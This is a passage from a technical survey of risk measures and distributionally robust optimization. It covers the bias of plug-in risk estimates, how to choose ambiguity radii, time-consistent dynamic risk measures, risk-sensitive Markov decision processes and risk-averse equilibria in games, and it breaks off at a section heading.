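The plug-in estimate of entropic risk takes the sample average of exp(−θX), then its logarithm. The sample average is correct on average, but the logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[ (1/θ) log(sample average of exp(−θX)) ] < (1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θX)] = ρ(X),

unless X is constant. In the running example, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), X = (2, 0, −4) and θ = 0.5, the true risk is 1.348. Five independent draws miss the bad outcome with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the estimate then suggests that the holder can withdraw money:

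| Bad outcomes in five draws | Probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | −1.06 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 2.40 |
| 3 or more | 0.058 | 3.15 |
| All samples | 1 | 0.88 |

Samples with too many bad outcomes give estimates that are too high, but not by enough to compensate. For larger samples the shortfall is roughly 1.93/n, or about 0.02 for a hundred draws.

Average value at risk has the same problem. At level 0.4 it is 2 for X, but the average of the two worst losses in five draws has an expected value of only 1.65. The estimate is too low because the formula minimizes over a single number t. If t is fixed at its best value under P, the sample version is correct on average. The plug-in estimate instead uses the best t for the sample, which can only lower the result. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*,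 use this argument for divergence penalties and budgets in general.

Sadana and colleagues simulated the gamma-distributed insurance losses from the earlier example 10,000 times and found that the more risk-averse insurers still substantially underestimated the risk with 500 records. At θ = 2, about half of the average of exp(θ × loss) comes from the largest 1 per cent of losses, and about a third comes from the largest 0.2 per cent. More than a third of samples of 500 contain no loss that large.

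One remedy is to estimate the bias by simulation and add it back. Sadana and colleagues fit a distribution to the records, draw many artificial samples of size n from it, and take the median gap between the fitted distribution's risk and the samples' plug-in estimates. Resampling the records themselves gives too small a correction, because they lack the extreme losses that cause the bias. Fitting a mixture of normal distributions by maximum likelihood also gives too small a correction. The mixture works better when it is fitted to match either how entropic risk varies between subsets of the data or the largest losses in those subsets. Both methods still infer the tail from the available records.

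Optimization introduces a second bias, often called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that someone has five draws from each of three independent positions with the same distribution as X. With probability 0.70, at least one position has no losses in its sample, and someone minimizing estimated risk will choose such a position even though its true risk is still 1.348.

### Three ways to compute a robust decision

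The most direct method solves the adversary's problem exactly on the n records. For a given decision, one computes all n losses and then the adversary's weights, which are exponential in the loss under the entropic penalty and fall on the worst fraction λ of the losses for average value at risk. A fixed budget of relative entropy also requires a search for the matching θ. One then updates the decision using the weighted average of the loss gradients, and repeats. This is reliable, but every step requires a pass through all the data.

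Alternatively, one can eliminate the adversary and minimize over the decision and the number t together. The objective is then an ordinary average over records, so a randomly chosen record gives a gradient that is correct on average but noisy. For average value at risk at level 0.01, the gradient with respect to the decision is multiplied by 100 when the record's loss is above t and is zero when the loss is below t. With the entropic penalty, the exponential overflows double precision when its exponent exceeds about 710. A fixed budget adds a second unknown, the multiplier, and Levy and colleagues report that earlier researchers could not get the resulting method to converge in practice.

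*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses a one-number search to train language models from human feedback, with spans of text as the outcomes. At each step, the search finds the risk aversion that matches a relative-entropy budget. The algorithm then gives the spans exponential weights and updates the model using the weighted loss.

The third approach updates the decision and the adversary in turn. The adversary keeps a weight for every record and raises the weights of those with large losses, while the decision-maker takes a small step to reduce the weighted loss. Each update can take little computation, but the known guarantees for such methods get worse as the number of records grows. For large ambiguity sets, Levy and colleagues found these guarantees weaker than those for the exact method.

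### Biased gradients from small batches

Estimating the gradient by solving the adversary's problem on a small batch of records is biased, because the adversary can only reweight what is in the batch. In the running example, the worst-case probability of the bad outcome is 0.753, but with batches of five its average weight is only 0.547. A third of the batches do not contain the outcome, and the others cannot give it enough extra weight to compensate. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but leaves this bias unchanged. The algorithm therefore minimizes the average risk of a batch, which is lower than the risk over the full data.

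Larger batches reduce the bias. For average value at risk, Levy and colleagues bound the error in the objective by a multiple of 1/√(λn), where n is now the batch size, and for the chi-square penalty by a multiple of 1/n. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) proves a 1/n bound for the gradient itself in a related problem. The batch can also grow during the calculation. In its portfolio experiment, *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) minimizes entropic risk with 2k samples in round k, so early rounds need less computation and later ones are more accurate.

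Multilevel Monte Carlo removes most of the bias without always using large batches. It computes the gradient on a small batch, then picks a larger batch size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the one before. On the larger batch, it subtracts the average gradient of the two halves from the gradient of the whole, which estimates how much bias disappears when the batch doubles. It divides this difference by the probability of picking that size and adds the result to the small-batch gradient. The sum equals, on average, the gradient for the largest permitted batch. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning* (2020) also uses this method. Levy and colleagues proved that their version is close to the best possible in the worst case for average value at risk, but in their experiments its noise made it slower than ordinary batches of a well-chosen size.

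Changing the penalty slightly can remove the batch bias altogether. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, start from the one-number formula for entropic risk and replace exp(y) with

(1/δ) log(1 + δ exp(y)),

where δ is a small positive number. This function grows like a straight line for large y, so it avoids the overflow, and the objective is again an ordinary average with unbiased gradients. In the dual representation, the adversary now pays a modified relative entropy and cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/δ. For X the modified risk is 1.345 at δ = 0.001, very close to 1.348, but only 1.04 at δ = 0.1. A smaller δ is more accurate but allows noisier gradients.

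Gladin and colleagues tested the method by fitting a linear model to 20,640 California housing records. It did about as well as the plain batch gradient with batches of 1,000, and usually better with batches of 10 or 100. The best compromise was δ = 0.001. They compared values of the training objective, so the results show better optimisation but not necessarily better predictions on new data.

Even unbiased gradients can be so noisy that their variance is infinite. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find more than 100 new bounds on the work that optimization methods require, with computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. One of the bounds guarantees that a version of Adam, a standard training method, converges under infinite-variance noise.

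### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the size of an ambiguity set around P̂ is to make it large enough to contain the true distribution P with high probability. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) studies the ball of distributions Q with KL(P̂,Q) ≤ r. This reverses the usual order of the arguments, so the adversary can put probability on outcomes that have not yet occurred. Suppose five draws give the first outcome three times and the second twice. With the usual order, the worst expected loss of X never exceeds 0, whatever the budget. In the reversed ball, the third outcome can have probability as high as 1 − exp(−r), provided the modeller knows that it is possible, and the ball contains the true P once r reaches 0.225.

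The reversed ball comes with a guarantee for every sample size. Assume that there are d possible outcomes, all of them known, and that the n records are independent draws from the same distribution P. A bound from large-deviations theory then gives

Probability that KL(P̂,P) exceeds r ≤ (n + 1)^d exp(−rn).

Whenever KL(P̂,P) is at most r, the adversary could choose P itself, so the worst expected loss is at least the true expected loss. This holds for every decision at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The assumptions exclude, for example, a changing climate and records from neighbouring farms that suffer the same drought.

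The guarantee is expensive. With three outcomes and a hundred records, getting the bound down to 5 per cent requires r = 0.168. Asymptotic calibration gives much smaller radii by using the approximate distribution of relative entropy in large samples. If the hundred records happen to match P exactly, the choices compare as follows for X, whose true expected loss is −0.2:

| Aim of the radius | r | Worst expected loss |
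|---|---|---|
| Contain P with probability at least 0.95, for any sample size | 0.168 | 1.30 |
| Contain P with probability about 0.95, in large samples | 0.030 | 0.40 |
| Bound the loss of one decision fixed in advance, with probability about 0.95 | 0.0135 | 0.19 |

With any of these radii, someone choosing between X and nothing would reject X and forgo an average gain of 0.2. Someone using the plain sample average would accept X in about 80 per cent of samples of this size. The robust rule protects against accepting bad positions but often rejects good ones when the possible gain is small compared with the statistical error.

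Van Parys and colleagues also consider all estimates that depend continuously on the data and the decision, and whose probability of underestimating the true expected loss falls at least as fast as exp(−rn), up to slower-growing factors, whatever P is. They prove that the worst case over the reversed ball is the smallest such estimate for every decision and every empirical distribution. By contrast, the plain sample average underestimates the expected loss about half the time, however much data there is. But if r is fixed, the worst-case estimate never converges to the true value, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out. In the example, a radius of 0.168 would still give about 1.30 after a million records. A shrinking radius restores convergence but loses the exponential rate.

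People often choose the radius by cross-validation. They divide the records into several parts, compute decisions from all but one part using various radii, and see which radius does best on the part left out. This measures performance on new data directly, without a confidence level. But the performance measure must be reliable, and the plug-in estimate of entropic risk on the left-out records is again too low.

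Sadana and colleagues examined this problem in the design of catastrophe insurance, where one event can cause losses for many households at once. They used a Wasserstein set that limits how far any observation can move, because the worst-case entropic risk is infinite over the more common sets, which limit the average distance. When they chose the radius by cross-validation without their bias correction, the insurer's risk on new data was significantly higher and the recommended premiums were lower than with the correction. An insurer using a robust method could therefore still charge too little if it chose the radius by uncorrected cross-validation.

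### Performance on new data

In one experiment, Levy and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise digits, using features from an existing neural network. The training set combined 60,000 handwritten digits with only 600 typed ones, so an ordinary average gives typed digits little weight. Compared with a well-tuned standard method, DRO reduced the loss on the worst-performing subgroup by 17.5 to 27 per cent, with little effect on average performance. The loss was logarithmic, which penalises confident mistakes, but accuracy on the worst subgroup improved only slightly.

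The second experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the ten worst classes, DRO reduced the loss by 5 to 10 per cent and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. But average loss rose by up to 10 per cent and average accuracy fell by about one point. In both experiments, batches of 50 to 5,000 required 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step, so computation was not the main obstacle.

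Later work also found gains when the data change. Gladin and colleagues trained models to predict income from American census data, with different proportions of each state in the training and test sets. Their modified penalty gave errors similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, including on the worst-performing group. The experiments mainly compared ways of solving the robust problem, so they are weaker evidence that it was the right problem to solve.

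Other recent results suggest that standard ambiguity sets can be too cautious. Chen and Xu consider asset returns whose distribution is known to be elliptical, a family that includes the normal distribution and many with heavier tails. A generic ambiguity set does not use this knowledge, so the adversary can choose unrealistic distributions. Chen and Xu treat uncertainty about the centre and shape with Bayesian methods, and let the adversary control only how far returns tend to lie from the centre. In portfolio tests on simulated and real data, their method substantially outperformed both standard DRO and the plain sample average. The advantage depends on the distribution being at least roughly elliptical.

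There is also a theoretical reason to expect no gain from DRO in some problems. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) discusses work by Lam that compares methods by the gap between their decisions and the best possible one. Lam showed that, for sufficiently smooth problems and large samples, a risk-averse person would not prefer the gap left by any alternative, including DRO, to the gap left by minimizing the sample average. The 2026 paper studies cases that don't meet these conditions, including ones where extreme observations may need special treatment. Many routine forecasting problems are smooth and have plentiful data, so the case for DRO is stronger when samples are small, tails are heavy, or future data will come from a different population.

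Reweighting can also fail when the records are wrong. A mislabelled image has a large loss under a good model, so an adversary who puts weight on large losses will give that image more weight. Gladin and colleagues therefore combine transport with a penalty that lets the adversary discount some observations. With a quarter of the labels in a digit-recognition task corrupted, their algorithm reached a training objective of 0.50 in one setting, compared with 0.81 for an earlier algorithm. With 85 per cent of the labels corrupted, lower objectives could also bring better predictions.

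## Decisions over several stages

When a decision has several stages, the holder of a position can reassess it as new information rules out some outcomes. For each set of information that could be available at stage t, a conditional risk measure ρ_t applies a convex risk measure to the outcomes that remain, so the capital requirement ρ_t(X) depends on that information. Translation invariance now applies to any amount known at stage t, so adding that amount to the position lowers ρ_t(X) by the same amount. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of conditional risk measures, one for each stage. This definition does not require the assessments at different stages to be consistent.

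### A preference that reverses after one toss

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin twice and must choose between two plans. If the first toss is heads, plan A loses 4 or 0 depending on the second toss, and plan B loses 3 for sure. If the first toss is tails, neither plan loses anything. Average value at risk at level 0.5, the average over the worst half of the probability, gives:

| Plan | Risk after heads | Risk after tails | Risk before the tosses |
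|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Once the first toss is known, B is never riskier than A. Before the toss, however, A is less risky, because the worst half of its outcomes consists of one that loses 4 and one that loses nothing.

A dealer could exploit this. Suppose the person holds B, and the dealer offers to exchange it for A at a fee of 0.5. The exchange lowers the risk from 3 to 2.5, so the person accepts. After heads, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.5, and the person accepts again because B is now less risky by 1. The person ends up losing 4 after heads and 0.5 after tails, but would have lost 3 and 0 by keeping B.

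The reversal occurs because the adversary's limit resets after the first toss. Before the first toss, the adversary may at most double the probability of each of the four outcomes, so the probability of two heads can reach 0.5. After a first head, the adversary may double probabilities again, which can make a second head certain.

A dynamic risk measure is time consistent if this cannot happen: whenever X is no riskier than Y at the next stage, whatever the news, X is also no riskier now. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show that this is equivalent to a recursion,

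ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(−ρ_{t+1}(X)).

A risk measure is time consistent if a position that is at least as risky as another at the next stage, in every state, is also at least as risky today. This is equivalent to requiring that today's risk stays the same when the position is replaced by a loss equal to the capital it will require at the next stage. Time consistency implies this property because the position and its replacement have the same risk at the next stage. The converse follows from monotonicity, since a higher capital requirement at the next stage means a larger replacement loss and therefore at least as much risk today.

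Changing only the later assessments cannot make average value at risk time-consistent. In the example, a loss of c after heads and nothing after tails has risk c beforehand. Since A has risk 2 beforehand, the recursion would require A to have risk 2 after heads. Adding a sure loss of 3 after tails makes the worst half of the outcomes losses of 4 and 3, so the risk beforehand is 3.5. But the recursion would give only 3, the risk of a loss of 2 after heads and 3 after tails. Acciaio and Penner report the general result that no time-consistent dynamic convex risk measure with the usual continuity property starts from average value at risk.

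### Working backwards

The standard remedy is to choose a risk measure for a single step and apply it repeatedly, starting from the last step. With average value at risk at level 0.5, the last step gives plan A a risk of 4 after heads and 0 after tails. Treating these values as losses and applying the measure again gives 4. The same procedure gives 3 for plan B, so B is now preferred at both stages. A nested measure built this way satisfies the recursion. Conversely, Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure of a sequence of costs must have this form. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) starts from this result.

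The nested risk is harder to interpret, because it is an average of averages and doesn't correspond to any fixed share of the outcomes. It also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If a single draw at the first stage decides whether the holder loses 4, with probability 0.25, and nothing happens at the second stage, the nested risk is 2. Plan A has the same distribution of losses, but its nested risk is 4 because its uncertainty is resolved in two steps.

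Nesting can also be extremely cautious. Suppose a position loses 1,000 only if ten fair coin tosses all come up heads, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. Average value at risk at level 0.5 is 1.95 when applied once to the whole position. The nested version is 1,000, because the worst-case probabilities make heads certain at every toss. A milder level of 0.933 at each step limits the total reweighting over ten tosses to a factor of two and lowers the nested risk to 1.95. But if the first toss alone decides the loss of 1,000, this milder nested measure gives 536 while the single calculation at level 0.5 gives 1,000, so no one-step level reproduces the original measure for both positions.

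In other cases nesting requires less capital. Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries, one with equally likely payoffs of −10, 10 and 10, and the other with −20, 20 and 20. At level 2/3, each lottery has zero risk, because the average of its two worst payoffs is zero. The nested risk is therefore zero. Before the toss, however, the worst four of the six possible payoffs are −20, −10, 10 and 10, so ordinary average value at risk is 2.5. The nested number is easier to defend in this example, because a supervisor who used the ordinary one would demand capital today for a position that will certainly need none tomorrow.

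### How penalties add up

Time consistency also has a simple form in terms of the adversary. For any distribution Q over the whole sequence of events, let α₀(Q) be the minimal penalty at the start, α₀,₁(Q) the penalty for changing the probabilities of the first stage alone, and α₁(Q) the penalty, once the first stage is known, for changing what follows. Acciaio and Penner show that, under the usual continuity condition, a dynamic convex risk measure is time consistent exactly when the corresponding equation holds at every stage. At the start it is

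α₀(Q) = α₀,₁(Q) + E_Q[α₁(Q)].

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the total penalty is the expected sum of the one-step penalties. The expectation uses the adversary's probabilities, so changes to a branch add little to the total if the adversary has made that branch unlikely.

Relative entropy has this additive property, so entropic risk with constant θ is time consistent. At θ = 0.5, the entropic risk of plan A is 2.868 after heads and 0 after tails. Applying the measure again gives 1.909, the same as a direct calculation from the four outcomes. In the worst case, the first toss is heads with probability 0.807, and after heads the second is heads with probability 0.881. The penalty for changing the first toss's probabilities is 0.407. The penalty for changing the second's is 0.656, but it applies only after heads, so it contributes 0.529. The expected loss under the worst-case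 probabilities is 2.845, and subtracting both contributions gives 1.909.

A worst-case distribution for the whole position remains a worst case at every later stage that has positive probability under it. The adversary can therefore announce a complete plan at the start and never gain by departing from it.

If θ changes over time, full consistency generally fails, but a one-sided version may still hold. When θ never increases, the capital requirement calculated directly is at least as large as the one calculated backwards. With θ = 1 before the tosses and 0.5 afterwards, plan A has a direct risk of 2.67 and a backward risk of 2.23. Acciaio and Penner argue that this one-sided property, called rejection consistency or prudence, suits regulators because every later adjustment to the capital requirement is an acceptable risk today.

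### The special place of entropic risk

Nested average value at risk is time consistent, but it depends on when information arrives. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that a time-consistent measure that depends only on the final distribution must be entropic if it is also relevant, meaning that it assigns positive risk to any position that can lose but cannot gain.

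Suppose the first stage decides which of several lotteries the holder will face. Time consistency lets us replace each lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing the overall risk. Kupper and Schachermayer show that if a certainty equivalent has this property, depends only on the distribution, and satisfies monotonicity and continuity conditions, then it must come from expected utility. Translation invariance then leaves only linear and exponential utility, by de Finetti's result mentioned earlier.

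The original theorem assumed infinitely many stages. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two are enough. They assume monotonicity, translation invariance, zero risk for the zero position, relevance and time consistency, and that the initial risk depends only on the distribution of the final payoff. They also assume that each stage brings a new independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. They do not need convexity or continuity. The risk measure must then be entropic with the same θ throughout, where θ may be negative, zero (the expected loss) or infinite (the largest loss). Convexity excludes negative values of θ, and coherence leaves only the expected loss and the largest loss.

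Beiglböck and colleagues question the assumption that only the final distribution matters. Under that assumption, a loss that becomes known tomorrow carries the same risk as an equally distributed loss that remains uncertain until the last day. They propose a weaker condition, under which two positions have the same risk if they agree in both their final distribution and the way information about them arrives. If relevance and the Fatou property also hold, the time-consistent measures that satisfy this condition are exactly those obtained by nesting one-step measures that depend only on the distribution. The weaker condition seems better for a firm that must meet capital demands on intermediate dates, because the timing of news is part of its risk.

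### Markov decision processes

Listing every possible history is impractical in a long decision problem, so a Markov decision process assumes that the current state contains all the relevant information. In state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state with probabilities P_{s,a}. A reward received one step later counts for β times as much, where the discount factor β is less than 1. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Dynamic programming finds the best policy using the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

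Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, replace that expectation with a convex risk measure:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − β ρ_{s,a}(V) }.

Here V is treated as a position, with the next state as the outcome. Because monotonicity and translation invariance limit how fast ρ can change, changing V by at most d changes the right-hand side by at most βd. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

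Their main theorem gives the same values a second meaning. In the second problem, an adversary may replace P_{s,a} by another distribution Q at every step, but must pay the minimal penalty α_{s,a}(Q) of the risk measure. Substituting the dual representation into the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max over a of min over Q of { r(s,a) + β ( E_Q[V] + α_{s,a}(Q) ) }.

This is the Bellman equation of a problem in which the decision-maker maximizes total discounted reward plus penalties and the adversary minimizes it. The two problems have the same values for the best policy and for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The decision-maker has a deterministic best policy, and the adversary has a worst-case distribution that depends only on the state and action. If the penalty is zero inside an ambiguity set and infinite outside it, the result is a robust Markov decision process,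 the multi-stage version of DRO.

For example, suppose careful farming earns 1 a year and is safe, while intensive farming earns 1.5 but has a 5 per cent chance each year of ruining the soil, after which the farm earns nothing. With β = 0.9, careful farming is worth 10 and intensive farming 10.34, so a risk-neutral farmer chooses intensive farming. With an entropic measure and θ = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of ruin to 12.5 per cent. A single year of intensive farming followed by careful farming is then worth only 9.76, so the farmer chooses careful farming every year.

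The recursive rule differs from maximizing exponential utility of the total discounted reward. Because β ρ_θ(V) equals the entropic risk of βV with risk aversion θ/β, the rule applies greater risk aversion to uncertainty about present values the further ahead that uncertainty lies. With β = 0.9 per year, the effective risk aversion almost triples over ten years. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual equivalence with exponential utility holds for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of stages.

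### Random policies and separate choices

Earlier Markov risk measures, which Ruszczyński introduced in 2010, first combine the randomness of the policy with that of the environment, then measure the risk of the mixture. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the risk of each action separately and average the results. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with a sure loss of 2 and one with no loss. Under average value at risk at level 0.5, the earlier approach gives a risk of 2 and the new one gives 1.

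In the earlier formulation, the adversary can also reweight the decision-maker's own coin tosses, so its options depend on the policy. The new formulation removes this dependence, which helps with computation. If every state remains reachable under the worst-case transitions, gradient methods that use exact gradients converge to the best policy. Huang and co-authors had shown that Markov risk measures can lack the property this guarantee relies on. However, for randomized policies the value is no longer a time-consistent dynamic risk measure of the total reward. The two formulations agree on every deterministic policy. They also have the same optimal value whenever randomizing cannot improve on the best deterministic policy, which is true of many risk measures but can fail for those based on deviations from the mean.

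The equivalence theorem also relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses probabilities separately for each state and action, and can choose again at each step. Consider a position that loses 4 if two tosses of a coin differ, where the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If both tosses have the same unknown bias, they differ with probability at most 0.5, and the worst expected loss is 2. A rectangular adversary can make tails more likely after heads and heads more likely after tails, which raises the worst expected loss to 2.4.

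Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst transition in each state separately, so it exaggerates the risk when one unknown quantity governs many states. A farmer unsure how fast the climate is warming, for example, would guard against a different rate of warming in every field. But the assumption makes dynamic programming possible. Without it, the worst transition in one state depends on the adversary's choices in other states, and the problem no longer separates into single steps.

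In simulations, Zhang and colleagues placed an agent on a ring of 14 states, where moves sometimes missed their target by one step. When misses were rare, an agent with θ = 0.1 stayed at the state with the largest reward, in a risky area, but one with θ = 1 moved to a safer area with smaller rewards. The researchers then changed the transition probabilities to test the policies when the model was wrong. The risk-sensitive policies outperformed the risk-neutral one after large changes, but policies with a larger θ tended to do worse after small changes.

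### Objectives that need a larger state

Decision-makers who care about the risk of the total result as seen from the start can still use dynamic programming for many objectives if they add information to the state. For average value at risk, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev turns the problem into minimizing an expected excess loss above a number t. For a fixed t, the decision-maker needs to know only the current state and the losses so far. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses an enlarged state of this kind for static risk measures and shows that the best policy is deterministic and depends on the past only through the current state and accumulated cost.

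In the coin-toss example, the best t for plan A is 0. If the holder keeps t = 0 after heads, the expected excess loss is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the holder stays with A as planned. This consistency depends on keeping the original t, and someone who recalculated average value at risk after heads would still want to switch. The approach suits people who can commit to a plan, such as a fund with a fixed mandate, better than those who will reconsider at every stage.

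*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) optimizes Value at Risk by minimizing the probability that total reward falls below a fixed target, then searching for the best target. For a finite number of stages, minimizing this probability again requires a larger state. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average excess return by its standard deviation, is also difficult to optimize. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) replaces it with a sequence of problems that contain no ratio. Each solution gives a new Sharpe ratio, which becomes a parameter in the next problem. When that parameter equals the optimal ratio, the problem has the same best policy as the original one. Dynamic programming can therefore still be used in some cases where the ordinary Bellman equation fails, although larger states and repeated solutions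 can require much more computation.

### Learning a policy from simulations

When the transition probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list, reinforcement learning can look for a good policy by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) train one neural network, the critic, to estimate the remaining nested risk in each state and another, the actor, to choose actions.

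The algorithm simulates complete episodes under the current policy. At each visited state it also simulates many possible next steps, 1,000 in the experiments, and solves the adversary's problem on this sample. The resulting risk becomes the critic's training target. The actor then changes its policy using the adversary's weights, so that bad next steps count for more. The algorithm alternates between the two networks until training ends. (In the printed pseudocode, the critic's target adds the penalty; it should be subtracted, as in the paper's equations.)

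Coache and Jaimungal trained agents to minimise expected cost, nested average value at risk, or a version of the latter with a relative-entropy penalty. In a trading problem with a price that tends to return to its average, the risk-neutral agent traded on small deviations, while the risk-averse agents waited for larger ones. In a second problem, agents hedged an option with trading costs and volatility they could not observe, and greater risk aversion made the final profits less variable. In a third, a rover crossed uncertain terrain beside a cliff, with a cost of 100 for going over the edge. The risk-neutral rover stayed close to the cliff to avoid detours, and more risk-averse rovers kept further away. Overall, risk-averse training reduced the variance of the results and the number of large losses.

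These tests used the same simulated environments as the training, so they show that the algorithm can produce cautious behaviour, but not that it still does so when the simulator is wrong. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any visited state, and training took up to 24 hours. There is no proof that the method finds the best policy. The adversary can reweight the policy's own random choices, so the possible failure of gradient methods for Markov risk measures applies here too.

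More recent work, such as *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), also learns hedging policies by minimizing a nested risk. A risk measure is elicitable if one can estimate it by minimizing an average score, as one estimates a mean by minimizing squared errors. A network can then learn the conditional risk from ordinary episodes, which can remove the need to simulate a thousand next steps at every state.

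Zhang and colleagues use a related idea for entropic risk when only a fixed set of past records is available. Their network learns the average of the exponential, and the algorithm then takes the logarithm, which avoids the bias of taking logarithms of small-sample averages. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, their error bound contains the factor exp(θ/(1 − β)), which is about 485 million at θ = 1 and β = 0.95. They do not know whether the exponential factor is unavoidable in their setting, and they recommend keeping θ on the same scale as 1 − β. This limits how much risk aversion the guarantee can usefully cover over long horizons.

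## Games in which each player faces an imagined adversary

So far the adversary has distorted the probabilities of events such as droughts and coin tosses, which do not respond to the decision-maker. In a game, the uncertain events are the choices of other players, who try to anticipate what everyone else will do.

### Mixed strategies and quantal responses

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use a small inspection game as a test case. A firm can cheat or comply with a rule, and an inspector decides at the same time whether to visit. In each cell, the firm's payoff comes first:

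| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cheats | 0, −3 | 5, −5 |
| Firm complies | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm always cheats, the inspector visits, so the firm prefers to comply, so the inspector stays away, and the firm cheats again. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Here the firm cheats with probability 0.6 and the inspector visits with probability 0.4. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as complying, and both of the inspector's actions have an expected payoff of −1.8. Each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between their two actions.

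Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but no efficient general method is known for computing one, even with two players. People in experiments also often deviate from equilibrium, partly because they make mistakes. Economists model these mistakes with quantal responses, in which a player chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In the logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(payoff/ε), where ε measures the noise. An action worth 1 more than its only alternative is chosen 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and 88 per cent at ε = 0.5.

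A player without noise behaves in the same way if they minimize expected loss plus ε times a convex function ν of their own strategy π. If ν is the negative entropy, the sum of π log π, the solution is the logit response, by the same calculation that gave the exponential weights of entropic risk. Another common choice of ν is the log barrier, the negative of the sum of log π, which also keeps every probability above zero.

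### Risk aversion toward the other players

In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) combine risk aversion with noise in the players' choices. Each player i applies a convex risk measure to the randomness in the other players' actions. An imagined adversary replaces the reference distribution, which is the others' actual mixed strategy π₋ᵢ, with another distribution pᵢ and incurs a penalty Dᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ). The strategies form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium when no player can reduce the sum of their risk and noise term by changing strategy alone.

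There are two ways to define a player's risk. The aggregate form first averages the payoff over the player's own actions, which gives an average payoff for each combination of the opponents' actions, and then measures the risk of that position. The action-dependent form measures the risk of each of the player's actions separately and then averages. Suppose a player wins 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin the opponent has chosen and loses 1 otherwise, and the opponent picks each side half the time. If the player also guesses each side half the time, the average payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does, so the aggregate risk is 0. Each guess alone is an even bet with an entropic risk of 0.43 at risk aversion θ = 1, so the action-dependent risk is 0.43.

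Mazumdar and colleagues describe the aggregate form as the more conservative of the two. For given strategies, however, convexity makes the aggregate risk the lower one, because its adversary must use the same distribution against all of the player's actions. The two forms can also have quite different equilibria. With entropic risk and no noise, the inspection game gives:

| Players' attitude | Firm cheats | Inspector visits |
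|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Action-dependent, θ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Aggregate, θ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

An inspector can deter a cautious firm with fewer visits, and a cautious inspector will visit even if cheating is rare. In the aggregate form, the players also mix to hedge, and the inspector visits more often than in the action-dependent form.

Neither form counts a player's own mixing as a risk. This is a little odd, since a player who guesses at random in the coin game still wins or loses 1, but the aggregate form treats the position as safe. Both forms leave this risk out because aversion to one's own randomness can leave a game without an equilibrium, as Fiat and Papadimitriou showed in 2010.

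The inspection game illustrates how this happens. Suppose the firm applies average value at risk at level 0.5 to its final payoff, including the effect of its own mixing. If the inspector visits with probability 0.2, the worst half of the outcomes from cheating averages 3, which is what compliance pays. But if the firm tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cheat, it gets 0 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.4, and the worst half averages only 2.4. The firm therefore never wants to mix. It always cheats if the probability of a visit is below 0.2 and always complies if it is above 0.2. If the firm always cheats, the inspector always visits, and if the firm always complies, the inspector never visits. In both cases the firm then wants to switch.

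If the firm is neutral toward its own coin toss, mixing at a visiting probability of 0.2 is worth 3 as well, and an equilibrium exists again. More generally, both of the forms above make each player's loss a convex function of their own strategy. Mazumdar and colleagues combine this with continuity of the penalty and apply a theorem of Rosen from 1965 to show that an equilibrium always exists. (Entropic risk would be safe even if it covered the player's own mixing, because it ranks positions in the same way as exponential utility, and Nash's theorem covers expected utility.)

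### A zero-sum game that stops being zero-sum

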